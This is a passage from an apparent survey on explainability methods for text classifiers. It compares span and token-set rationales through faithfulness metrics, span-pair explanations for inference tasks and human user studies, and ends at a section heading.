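Comprehensiveness rises on every dataset, mostly because of the choice of scoring method. Choosing the type for each text adds only 0.04 on MultiRC, 0.02 on Evidence Inference, and 0.00 on SST and AG News. For top-k rationales of fixed length, choosing the scoring method alone raises comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.59 on MultiRC and from 0.28 to 0.41 on AG News.

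Sufficiency falls on every dataset compared with the best fixed setting. The largest loss is on Evidence Inference, where it falls from 0.85 for fixed spans to 0.49. With length and method chosen per text, spans alone score 0.76 and token sets alone score 0.36. The combined figure is closer to the score for token sets, so the procedure probably chose token sets for most abstracts, perhaps two-thirds of them. (This estimate assumes that the texts given each type were typical.)

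Anyone who wants a passage that supports the prediction by itself would therefore do better with fixed spans on these abstracts. Chrysostomou and Aletras leave a search for the most sufficient rationale to future work.

### Selecting on the measure used for scoring

The gains in comprehensiveness may come from the search itself, which maximises nearly the same quantity. If a search maximised comprehensiveness directly and included every fixed rationale among its candidates, it would score at least as high on average as any fixed setting, even if some of the token scores were random.

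In practice, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is very close to comprehensiveness. With two labels, the divergence grows as the probability of the predicted label falls, so the two criteria can lead to different rationales only when removing one of the candidates makes the classifier more confident. With three or more labels they can differ more, because the divergence also changes when probability shifts among the other labels.

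In an appendix, the study changes the selection criterion from the divergence to the drop in the predicted label's probability, which is comprehensiveness without the rule that turns negative values into zero. The change made almost no difference to the scores. Averaged over the datasets, normalised comprehensiveness was about 0.64 and sufficiency was 0.38 with either criterion.

The appendix also varies how finely the procedure searches. For spans on Evidence Inference, these were the results with the length and the scoring method chosen per text:

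| Step between lengths | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the text | 0.62 | 0.84 | 8.4% |
| 2% of the text | 0.67 | 0.76 | 7.1% |
| One token | 0.70 | 0.68 | 6.1% |

A finer search raises the score it maximises and lowers the other. Shorter rationales probably account for part of the fall in sufficiency, but the table shows that a search can easily improve comprehensiveness without producing a better explanation overall.

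*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives stronger evidence that searching alone can raise a score. It draws random subsets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. The selected subsets beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although no attribution method had ranked their tokens.

Chrysostomou and Aletras present an ablation study as evidence that their procedure works. Comprehensiveness fell as they removed scoring methods from the pool, for example from 0.84 to 0.70 on Evidence Inference without scaled attention. But a search with fewer candidates will usually find a lower maximum, so the drop doesn't answer the objection. A better test would be to add several sets of random scores to the pool and see whether comprehensiveness rose by as much.

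The objection has limits. The selection did not use sufficiency, yet choosing the scoring method for each text gave significantly more sufficient top-k rationales than a fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons (six methods on four datasets). On AG News, it beat even the best fixed method, by 0.44 to 0.37. The search also did not always raise comprehensiveness. For top-k on SST, choosing only the length for each text lowered comprehensiveness from 0.54 to 0.52, which a complete search on comprehensiveness could not do.

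High scores on both measures can still leave the explanation unclear. In the bone-graft abstract, the question was about Lenke scores at 12 months, and the classifier wrongly answered that they had increased. The fixed-length rationale and the shorter one chosen for that text each scored a perfect 1.0 on both measures. The fixed-length rationale also contained the correct finding, that there was no difference at 12 months, but the scores could not show that the classifier had ignored it.

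### Random baselines

Random rationales show how much of a score comes from removing or keeping any text at all. They must have the same type and length as the real rationale, because chance scores differ between contiguous spans and scattered token sets.

In the film review, a random set of three tokens has a 45% chance of including at least one of the two cues and a 5% chance of including both. A random three-token span has a 40% chance of including one cue and can't include both. Suppose that removing one cue lowers confidence by 0.04, removing both lowers it by 0.40, and removing other words has no effect. The average comprehensiveness is then about 0.035 for random sets and 0.016 for random spans, so comparing the real span with random sets would make the span look worse than it should.

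Subtracting the matching baseline from the unnormalised scores leaves about 0.37 for the token set and 0.02 for the span. The gap remains in this example, but smaller gaps, such as those on SST and MultiRC, could shrink or reverse. Chrysostomou and Aletras included random token scores as a baseline, but did not subtract them from the best scores in their comparison of types.

Real attributions score higher than random ones less often than one might expect. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested top-k rationales on the same four datasets. They paired each real attribution with a random one for the same text and calculated how often each measure scored the real one higher. They averaged over five rationale lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text.

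The real attribution had higher normalised comprehensiveness than the random one in only 39.4% of pairs, and higher normalised sufficiency in 34.9%. Ties count against the real attribution, so the random one did not necessarily score higher in all the other pairs. Even so, the low figures are reason not to treat a single text's score as proof that its rationale is faithful.

One reason may be repetition. In an abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens included many copies of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.813, while a random set of the same length, with more varied words, scored 0.853.

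Length also affects the comparison. On SST and AG News, as rationales grew longer, both measures first became better at separating real from random attributions, then worse. Zhao and Aletras suggest the decline occurs because a long random selection contains enough information to be hard to outscore. Comparisons of types should therefore report random baselines at several lengths.

### Unnatural inputs

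Erasure tests give the classifier text unlike its training data, and the strangeness of this text could affect the two types differently:

- In the sufficiency test, a span is a piece of ordinary text, while a token set is usually ungrammatical. Strangeness could lower the score of the token set.
- In the comprehensiveness test, removing a span leaves long stretches of ordinary text, while removing a token set damages the text in many places. This could reduce confidence and raise the token set's score.

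Both effects would produce the pattern on SST, AG News and Evidence Inference even if the two types contained equally good evidence. MultiRC doesn't fit, so strangeness can't explain all the results, but it may explain some of the differences on the other datasets.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* argues that a classifier's response to texts with missing tokens depends partly on its random starting weights, not only on what it learned from the data. It proposes including such texts in the training data. Explanations often scored worse for classifiers trained this way, which suggests that unfamiliar input can inflate the scores of explanations for ordinary classifiers. But the training texts had tokens missing at random, so the experiment does not show whether unfamiliar input affects the scores of scattered sets more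 than those of spans.

Indirect evidence suggests that token sets may have more than half as much useful information as spans. When Jain and colleagues retrained classifiers on rationales from Evidence Inference, those trained on spans scored only 0.02 to 0.05 higher in F1 than those trained on token sets.

Carton and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on full texts with classifiers trained on human rationales, testing both on the rationales. Training on rationales improved accuracy on four of six datasets. The improvement was significant on e-SNLI, where people had marked individual words. This could be because scattered words are especially unlike the full texts an ordinary classifier is trained on. But people marked close to 40% of the tokens when one sentence followed from the other and 16% when the pair was neutral, so the classifier trained on rationales could have learned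 to use the number of marked words to predict the label.

The way a test removes tokens may also matter. Deleting the unselected words puts "superb" next to "truly", so the classifier may treat them as one phrase. The supplement to the 2021 paper explains that deletion changes the position information of the remaining tokens, while a mask that stops the classifier from attending to the unselected words does not. The words in a span stay next to each other either way, so the choice between deletion and masking is more likely to affect token sets.

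A direct test would be to remove random spans and random token sets of equal length from the same texts, measure how the classifier's output changes, and then repeat the measurement with a classifier trained on both kinds of damaged text. If the difference between the types shrank after this training, the strangeness of the damaged text would explain at least part of the original difference.

### Soft erasure

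Zhao and Aletras propose tests that do not fully remove or keep any token unless its score is 0 or 1. A classifier represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Their method, soft erasure, randomly sets some of those numbers to zero, using the token's attribution score a, between 0 and 1:

- To measure soft sufficiency, keep each number with probability a.
- To measure soft comprehensiveness, keep each number with probability 1 − a.

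The classifier then runs on the altered vectors, and the normalised formulas stay the same. If "superb" has a score of 0.40 and its vector has 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 307 of them and the comprehensiveness test removes about 307. For "ending", with a score of 0.09, both figures are about 69.

Soft erasure doesn't require choosing a rationale length or type, because every token contributes according to its score instead of being either selected or unselected. It can't determine whether a span or a token set is the better rationale, because it evaluates the scores from which either could be extracted. If every selected token had a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0, soft erasure would be the same as ordinary erasure.

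Averaged over five scoring methods, soft comprehensiveness favoured the real attribution over the random one in 52.9% of pairs, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, up from 34.9%. In results broken down by dataset, the soft version did worse for comprehensiveness on MultiRC and for sufficiency on AG News. (The text of the paper names these two exceptions the other way round, but its table of results is clear.)

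These are real improvements, but 52.9% still indicates a weak ability to recognise a better explanation. Zhao and Aletras think finding a faithful scoring method matters more than finding a rationale of a particular length, and that how to display the scores should be a practical decision.

Soft erasure also makes the results depend on the scale of the scores instead of the length of the explanation. A method that gave every token an importance score of 1 would keep the whole text in the sufficiency test and remove all of it in the comprehensiveness test. It would get a perfect result on both without identifying which tokens matter. Comparisons between methods are fair only if the methods assign similar total importance to the text.

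### What sufficiency predicts

If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, highly sufficient rationales should be useful for training a model. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* with human rationales from six datasets. They used versions of BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo with 110 to 160 million parameters, which are small by current standards.

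They measured the drop in the probability of the correct label when the model received only the rationale, so a value near zero meant that the rationale was sufficient. They compared this drop with two kinds of learning:

- They trained models to identify which tokens belonged to the human rationale.
- They trained classifiers to put more attention on those tokens and checked whether the predictions improved.

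Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models learned to identify the rationale, and it did not reliably predict whether the attention training would help. For BERT, the correlation across datasets was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six tasks it was far from statistically significant.

The results for individual texts mostly went against expectations. For each model, Kamp and colleagues took the task on which attention training had helped most and compared the 10% of texts with the largest drops, where the rationale was least sufficient, with the 10% that had the smallest. After attention training, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the largest drops than on those with the smallest. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

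The link between large drops and correct predictions follows partly from the definition of the drop. The drop can be large only if the probability of the correct label is high on the full text, which usually means the prediction is correct. A strongly negative drop requires a low probability on the full text.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects how the rationale and the surrounding text interact, and they rename it "contextual impact". On this reading, the scores of 0.85 and 0.43 on Evidence Inference show that the classifier's prediction depends less on the missing context when it is given a span than when it is given a token set, where the missing context includes the words that connect the selected ones. The scores do not show that spans contain twice as much information as token sets.

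The same human rationales also scored differently with different models. Confidence usually fell when BERT received only the rationale, but it rose on average with ModernBERT. Deleting the unselected tokens and masking them gave similar scores for all four models, so the choice of model mattered more than the method of erasure in these tests. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the types using only BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa, and the size or even the direction of the differences between types could change with another model.

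## Linking spans across two texts

Some classifiers predict how two texts relate. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In fact-checking, it predicts whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The label depends on how parts of one text match or conflict with parts of the other, and neither a single span nor a token set can express that relation.

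*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) gives the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", which contradict each other. In the joined text, the shortest span containing both "women" and "men" is "women are running Two men", which makes no sense. The token set {women, running, men, walking} has all the important words but doesn't show which word conflicts with which.

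A reader can't always tell from a list of important tokens which spans correspond across two texts. In a fact-checking example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the most important tokens could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". This list doesn't show that "Los Angeles County" in one text corresponds to "the most populous county in the USA" in the other.

### Token pairs and span pairs

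Two types of explanation include the link itself:

- A token-pair explanation is a list of pairs, each with one token from each text and a score for the pair's importance.
- A span-pair explanation is a similar list in which each pair has one contiguous span from each text.

For the two sentences above, the token pairs could be (women, men) and (running, walking). The span pairs could be ("Two women", "Two men") and ("are running", "are walking").

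Ray Choudhury and colleagues asked three annotators to mark such pairs in 7,071 examples from SNLI, which contains premises and hypotheses, and FEVER, which contains claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The annotators marked both whole phrases and the key words inside them, and labelled how each pair was related. A contradiction needs at least one pair of opposites. If the hypothesis follows from the premise, each part of it must match something in the premise that means the same or is more specific, as "French dinner" is more specific than "dinner".

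Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed the marked pairs from the input of six BERT-family classifiers. For contradictions in SNLI, confidence fell by 0.215 per removed token for pairs of opposite key words and by 0.088 for pairs of opposite phrases. It fell by only 0.049 when they removed one marked phrase and a random phrase from the other text. The models evidently relied on words in both texts, and the extra words in a phrase diluted the effect. On refuted claims in FEVER, where the phrases were longer, removing pairs of opposite phrases lowered confidence by only 0.045 per token, less than removing one marked phrase with a random phrase (0.080) or two random phrases (0.065).

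### Louvain grouping

Finding span pairs automatically is harder than finding token pairs because there are far more candidates. Texts of 20 and 10 tokens have 200 token pairs but 11,550 span pairs (210 spans in one text times 55 in the other). Ray Choudhury and colleagues avoid scoring them all by building span pairs out of token pairs. They use Louvain community detection, an algorithm for finding groups in large networks:

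1. Score every token pair. They use attention weights from the last layer, taken from the attention head (one of several that work in parallel) that contributes most to the prediction.
2. Treat the tokens as a network. Each token has links only to tokens in the other text, and the strength of a link is the pair's score.
3. Start with every token in its own group, then merge and rearrange groups for as long as this increases modularity. Modularity is the share of link strength that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance.
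4. In each group, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans.
5. Pair the spans from one text with those from the other, and combine the scores of the token pairs they contain.

These are invented scores for the example, with the premise down the side and the hypothesis across the top:

| | Two | men | are | walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **women** | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
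| **are** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **running** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The scores add up to 1. The best grouping puts "Two women" with "Two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The links inside the first group add up to 0.52, compared with about 0.31 if links formed at random between tokens with the same total strengths. For the second group, the figures are 0.40 and 0.19. Modularity is the sum of the two differences, 0.41. A single group of all eight tokens would contain every link in both the actual network and a random one, so its modularity would be 0.

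Ray Choudhury and colleagues score each span pair by adding up its links, which gives 0.52 and 0.40. Later work, such as *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), averages the links instead, which gives 0.13 and 0.10 and the same ranking in this example.

This procedure does not require a span to be a meaningful phrase. For a premise about a girl in a wool hat and the hypothesis "A boy runs into a wall", the top pair was ("One tan girl", "a boy"), which explains the contradiction well. For two texts about a family enjoying the ocean waves and a family at a restaurant, the top pair was the uninformative ("feeling", "is").

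Keeping only the top three span pairs preserved the classifiers' accuracy much better than keeping random phrases. But removing the pairs reduced confidence less than removing random phrases did. The pairs were often sufficient without being comprehensive, much like the single spans on most datasets in the previous section.

### Comparing single tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared all three types on SNLI and FEVER in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. Their two classifiers, BERT and BART, are small by current standards. BART combines an encoder like BERT's with a decoder that can generate text.

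The single-token scores came from attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Shapley values average a token's effect on the output over many subsets of the other tokens. Each technique also has a version that scores token pairs, and Louvain grouping turned those pairs into span pairs. Two datasets, two models and three techniques give 12 cases for each comparison.

#### Equalising the number of tokens

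The top item of each type contains a different number of tokens. In the running example, the top span pair has four, the top token pair has two and the top single token has one. Longer rationales tend to do better on both erasure tests, so comparing top items would favour span pairs.

Sun and colleagues count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs of each text. They then add single tokens in order of importance until they reach the same number, and do the same with token pairs. Two token pairs can contain fewer than four distinct tokens. For example, (women, men) and (women, walking) contain only three, because both include "women".

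The erasure tests used up to three span pairs. These pairs determined the number of tokens, so the results apply only to the token counts that Louvain grouping happens to produce.

#### Faithfulness

Sun and colleagues count how often the predicted label changes, not how far confidence falls. Single tokens were the most comprehensive type in 7 of the 12 cases, and token pairs were in the other 5. Sun and colleagues attribute the fact that span pairs were never the most comprehensive to extra words that make a span coherent but don't contribute to the prediction.

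Span pairs were the most sufficient type in 7 of the 12 cases and single tokens in 3, which is a modest lead. If all three types were equally good and the cases were independent, any given type would come first in at least 7 cases about 7% of the time. The cases are not independent, because they share models and datasets.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. Its formula gives a higher score when the label stays the same, but in the captions of its detailed plots, lower is better.

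Comparisons with random selections were mixed:

- Single tokens always beat the random baseline on both tests.
- Span pairs always beat it on comprehensiveness, but struggled to beat it on sufficiency for FEVER.
- Token pairs also struggled on sufficiency for FEVER, and those based on integrated gradients mostly fell below the baseline on comprehensiveness.

Neither test checks the links, because both reduce the pairs to a set of tokens. The sensible pairs (women, men) and (running, walking) contain the same four tokens as the mismatched pairs (women, walking) and (running, men), so both pairings would get the same scores.

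#### Agreement, simulatability and complexity

The next table shows averages over the 12 cases, calculated from the results that Sun and colleagues published for each case. The figures in brackets are for random baselines.

| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on words | 64.9 (68.4) | 73.4 (71.1) | 73.5 (71.0) |
| Agreement with people on whole pairs | – | 21.3 (14.0) | 32.0 (24.5) |
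| Simulatability gain, explanation marked in the text | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Simulatability gain, explanation added at the end | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 2.33 (2.67) | 2.63 (2.67) | 2.23 (2.67) |

Agreement with people is scored from 0 to 100 and is high when an explanation's top-ranked items are the ones that annotators marked. When agreement was measured on individual words, single tokens scored below their random baseline in 10 of the 12 cases, token pairs in 4 and span pairs in 5. The choice of annotations may partly explain the poor results for single tokens. Sun and colleagues had no separate single-token annotations for FEVER, so they took the words from annotated pairs, which favours explanations that draw words from both texts.

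On whole pairs, span pairs scored higher than token pairs in all 12 cases, and their highest score was 57.4, for attention with BERT on SNLI. But random span pairs also scored higher than random token pairs. Span pairs averaged 7.4 points above their random baseline and token pairs 7.2 points above theirs, so the large difference in raw scores is weak evidence that spans find more plausible links. Span pairs scored below their baseline in one case and token pairs in three.

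People also disagree about exact phrase boundaries. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three annotators mark phrase pairs in SNLI, all three agreed exactly on only 24% of the different pairs marked. The figure was 65% when any overlap in both spans counted as a match.

**Simulatability** is how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Sun and colleagues used a second model in place of a person. They trained it to predict the first model's labels from texts with explanations, trained another copy on texts without them, and compared the two F1 scores. A gain of 4.8 means F1 was 4.8 points higher with explanations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

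When symbols inside the text marked the explanations, span pairs helped most in 10 of the 12 cases according to the published tables, although the paper's text gives the number as 9. When the explanations were added at the end, span pairs helped most in 8. Single tokens gave the largest individual gain, 8.3 points. Sun and colleagues don't report a random baseline for simulatability.

These gains don't necessarily mean that the explanations conveyed the model's reasons. The second model also received explanations at test time, and the choice of tokens can reveal the label, as it can in select-then-predict models, although Sun and colleagues argue that such explanations add no information. The format may also have helped span pairs, because a pair of two-word spans needs only two sets of symbols, while four separate tokens need four.

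**Complexity** measures how evenly importance is spread over the items in an explanation:

complexity = −Σ p ln p

Here, p is an item's share of the total score. Complexity is zero if one item has all the importance and highest if all items are equally important. Token pairs were more complex than random scores in 8 of the 12 cases, single tokens in 1 and span pairs in none. Sun and colleagues suggest that a more concentrated explanation is easier to understand, but the measure depends only on the scores, not on whether the words make sense.

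### Pairing or contiguity

Unlike single tokens, span pairs contain contiguous words within each text and link the two texts. Either property could explain a difference in results between the two types. Token pairs link the texts without using contiguous spans, so they help separate the effects of the two properties.

Token pairs and span pairs have almost the same average agreement about words, and both are well ahead of single tokens, which suggests that the advantage comes from pairing. On simulatability, token pairs do no better than single tokens, while span pairs do better than both. This suggests that contiguity helps, though the doubts about the format still apply.

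But token pairs and span pairs differ in more than contiguity, because Louvain grouping also changes which words appear together and how their scores combine. Sun and colleagues describe a span pair's score as an average, but their formula divides by the number of tokens rather than the number of token pairs, which favours longer spans.

The study also lacks a fourth type, contiguous spans without links. A useful test would compare a pair of spans, one from each text, with a token set that takes as many words from each text as the spans do. Neither would show links, so contiguity would be the main remaining difference.

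### Span pairs as a guide for written explanations

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study with its scientific content unchanged. It also describes later work that uses the three types to help models write explanations in ordinary sentences.

On e-SNLI, where the label depends on two sentences, token pairs and span pairs made one system's written explanations more faithful than single tokens did. Single tokens worked best on ComVE, where the task is to choose which of two statements makes sense. The thesis suggests that links between parts of the input matter less in that task.

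Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, applied Louvain grouping to larger language models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. Their system, CLUE, pairs spans between a claim and two pieces of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then uses the top three pairs to explain why it is uncertain.

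The faithfulness test inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. Without span pairs, the correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. Including span pairs in the prompt raised every correlation to zero or above, with a maximum of 0.089. Also steering the model's attention towards the spans raised the maximum to 0.102.

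These correlations are still weak, and the baseline prompt supplied no extracted spans, so the comparison doesn't show that span pairs are better than token sets. People found the unsteered explanations more helpful, although the steered ones were more faithful. The thesis suggests that the extracted spans were sometimes fragments, so an explanation that stayed close to them could leave out context that readers needed.

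## How people read and mark the two types

Researchers measure a rationale's plausibility either by asking people to read it and then use or rate it, or by comparing it with words that people marked themselves. Whether the rationale is a contiguous span or a scattered set of tokens affects both results, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The FRESH user study

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test with readers alongside their work on FRESH, a method that trains a predictor on rationales alone. They drew 100 test texts from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, leaving out Evidence Inference because it requires expert knowledge. For each text, they prepared a span and a token set from each of three sources: a random selection, their version of Lei and colleagues' model, and the best FRESH model. They also included the datasets' human rationales.

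Three crowd workers read each rationale without the rest of the text. They chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of the 100 texts for which the majority chose the correct label.

| Rationale | Movies: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
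| Human | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random span | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random token set | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, span | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, token set | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, span | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, token set | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

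Jain and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer spans. The readability ratings support this, since spans scored higher than token sets from the same source in all six comparisons. The gap for FRESH is large on MultiRC (3.68 against 2.50) but only 0.25 points on Movies.

The accuracy results are weaker, because FRESH spans led by five texts out of 100 on Movies and by four on MultiRC, gaps that could easily be due to chance. The types may also differ in scoring method on Movies, where the best FRESH model used gradients for spans and attention for token sets.

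#### What the random rationales show

On Movies, people chose the right label for 84 of 100 reviews when shown a random span and for 65 when shown a random token set. Both contained about 30% of the review, and no model had chosen either, so the difference of 19 reviews must come from how much people can get out of connected prose. Any long passage of a film review is likely to contain an opinion, and a reader can recognise it if the words are in order. Human accuracy in this kind of test therefore partly measures how readable the text is.

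Comparing each FRESH rationale with a random one of the same type changes the picture:

- On Movies, FRESH's selection adds 0.08 to the accuracy of spans (0.92 − 0.84) and 0.22 to that of token sets (0.87 − 0.65).
- On MultiRC, it adds 0.04 to spans and 0.07 to token sets.

Random spans leave less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference. On Movies, people made half as many errors with FRESH spans as with random spans, and 63% fewer with FRESH token sets than with random token sets. On MultiRC, the reductions were 11% and 17%. By this measure, choosing the right words helped readers more when the words were scattered, although the MultiRC differences are too small to rely on.

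#### Confidence without accuracy

The order reversed for Lei and colleagues' model on MultiRC, where people were right about 57 texts with its spans and 66 with its token sets. Random spans also led to more correct answers (65) than the model's spans did. The token sets may have done better because MultiRC's evidence is spread over several sentences, but the difference of nine texts could also be due to chance.

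People's average confidence was 2.90 with the spans and 2.45 with the token sets, even though they were no more accurate with the spans. They were also slightly more confident with random spans than with FRESH spans (2.85 against 2.78). Evidently, a fluent passage can make readers feel sure of an answer that it does not support.

A reader's preference for spans is evidence that they are plausible, not that they are faithful. FRESH's spans and token sets are both faithful by construction, yet their readability on MultiRC differs by more than a point. On Movies, random spans, which explain no model's prediction, were about as readable as FRESH's (3.80 against 3.88).

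#### Length changes the result

A second user study shows that the result of a comparison with random text can also depend on length. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that extracts a rationale of any chosen length. Like Lei and colleagues' model, it penalises switches between selected and unselected words.

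The researchers took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed people between 10% and 50% of each one. They replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length to hide the review's length. Each person saw a given review only once, because seeing it at several lengths would gradually have revealed most of it. The random baseline used the same lengths and accounted for the preference for adjacent words.

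When people saw only 10% of a review, they guessed its label correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random text. Longer rationales from LimitedInk did better than random text. At 50%, LimitedInk's F1 was 0.78 for negative reviews and 0.85 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.79 for random text. Accuracy began to level off when the rationales contained about 40% of the review, which is more than most rationale models select.

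Shen and colleagues did not compare spans with token sets. But if a rationale can be useless to readers at 10% of the text and useful at 30%, an advantage for one type at a single length may not hold at others. This caveat applies to FRESH, which showed readers only one length per dataset.

### How neighbouring words change the reading

The top-k rule selects each token separately, but readers may judge adjacent tokens together. If "truly" and "wonderful" are highlighted side by side, for example, a reader may treat them as one phrase.

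*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting one word affects how important the next word seems. In the paper's example, if an explanation scores "New" and "York" separately, the score of "New" might change how people read the score of "York".

In two experiments, people saw 150 sentences from Wikipedia, with every word coloured by its supposed importance to a model. They were told that the model was classifying whether each sentence was a fact. For one random word per sentence, they rated how important it was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 64 people, the colours were random. In the second, with 36 people, the colours showed SHAP values (estimates of each word's contribution) from a real model.

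A statistical model then predicted the ratings from the word's own colour, its length and other properties, and the difference in colour between the word and each neighbour. It treated two words as a phrase if they were grammatically joined and also occurred together unusually often. With random colours, two effects appeared:

- **Assimilation:** the rating moved towards the neighbour's colour. A moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was in the same phrase and had a stronger colour.
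- **Contrast:** the rating moved away from the neighbour's colour. A word seemed less important beside a more strongly coloured word from outside its phrase, on either side.

#### The size of the effect

The published results include an F statistic for each influence, which indicates how much it helps to explain the ratings relative to noise. This is only a rough guide to the size of these effects, which the results don't report in points on the seven-point scale. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

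| Influence on the rating | Random colours: F | p | SHAP colours: F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word's own colour | 580.89 | < 0.0001 | 18.85 | < 0.0001 |
| The word's length | 16.44 | < 0.0001 | 4.43 | < 0.0001 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 | 0.038 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Left neighbour, different phrase | 1.50 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 | 0.578 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
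| Right neighbour, different phrase | 0.47 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

People rated a word mostly by its own colour, and neighbouring words affected the rating much less than even the word's length did. The effect of a left neighbour in the same phrase is also statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four kinds of neighbour, and the effect did not appear with SHAP colours. With those colours, only the right neighbour in the same phrase had a significant effect, with assimilation for weakly coloured words and contrast for moderately coloured ones. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the experiments gave different results because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. They describe their study as a proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, with English text and crowd workers.

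#### Consequences for token sets

The study used shades of colour, whereas a rationale either marks a token or doesn't, so applying the findings to rationales takes some extrapolation. If assimilation also occurs with rationales, readers will treat adjacent marked tokens as one reason, although the top-k rule scored them separately. If contrast also occurs, a marked word will look more important among unmarked, unrelated neighbours than in a row of marked words. In the film review, "superb" would then stand out more than "wonderful", regardless of their scores.

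Readers may not treat a token set as k independent words. A span partly avoids this problem because it presents its words as a unit, but marking them all the same way makes "ending" look as important as "wonderful" when both are in the span. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word.

### How people mark rationales

Researchers often compare a model's rationale with a human one instead of asking readers for ratings. The result then depends on how people marked the text. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues combined datasets whose markings take very different forms. The table is calculated from the training data. A piece is one marked passage, and the units are approximate.

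| Dataset | Typical unit | Pieces per example | Tokens per piece | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | words | 2.2 | 1.8 | 27% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | short phrase | 1.0 | 7.4 | 27% |
| Movies | phrases | 8.7 | 7.7 | 9% |
| MultiRC | sentences | 2.3 | 21.5 | 17% |
| FEVER | sentences | 1.5 | 31.3 | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | short passages | 1.3 | 39.3 | 1% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | long passage | 1.0 | 110.2 | 7% |

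Only CoS-E and BoolQ have exactly one marked piece per example, as a contiguous rationale does. In the other datasets, people usually marked several pieces, most of them longer than a word, so human rationales often fall between the two types.

The instructions account for much of the variation. For e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise if the hypothesis followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If the pair was neutral, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A model that relied on the premise for a neutral pair would lose points because annotators weren't allowed to mark those words.

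People also mark longer pieces of text when asked for all the evidence. The original annotators of Movies did not have to mark everything, and they marked about 7% of the text in the validation reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark every piece of evidence in some of the reviews, they marked 19% of the text, and the average piece grew from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens.

SST has sentiment ratings for every phrase in a sentence, from single words upwards, but nobody marked the reasons for them. Carton and colleagues turned the ratings into rationales by selecting each phrase whose sentiment was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. This rule, rather than an annotator, determined whether the reference contained words or phrases.

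A mismatch in form can make a reasonable rationale look poor. *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023) compares FRESH token sets from whole articles with human rationales of one to three sentences. Few of the model's tokens were in the human rationales, probably because they came from all over the article. In one example, the token set contained almost all the main keywords of the human rationale, but in scattered positions. Despite the low agreement, the predictor was about as accurate with the token sets as with the full articles.

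### Token F1 and span-overlap F1

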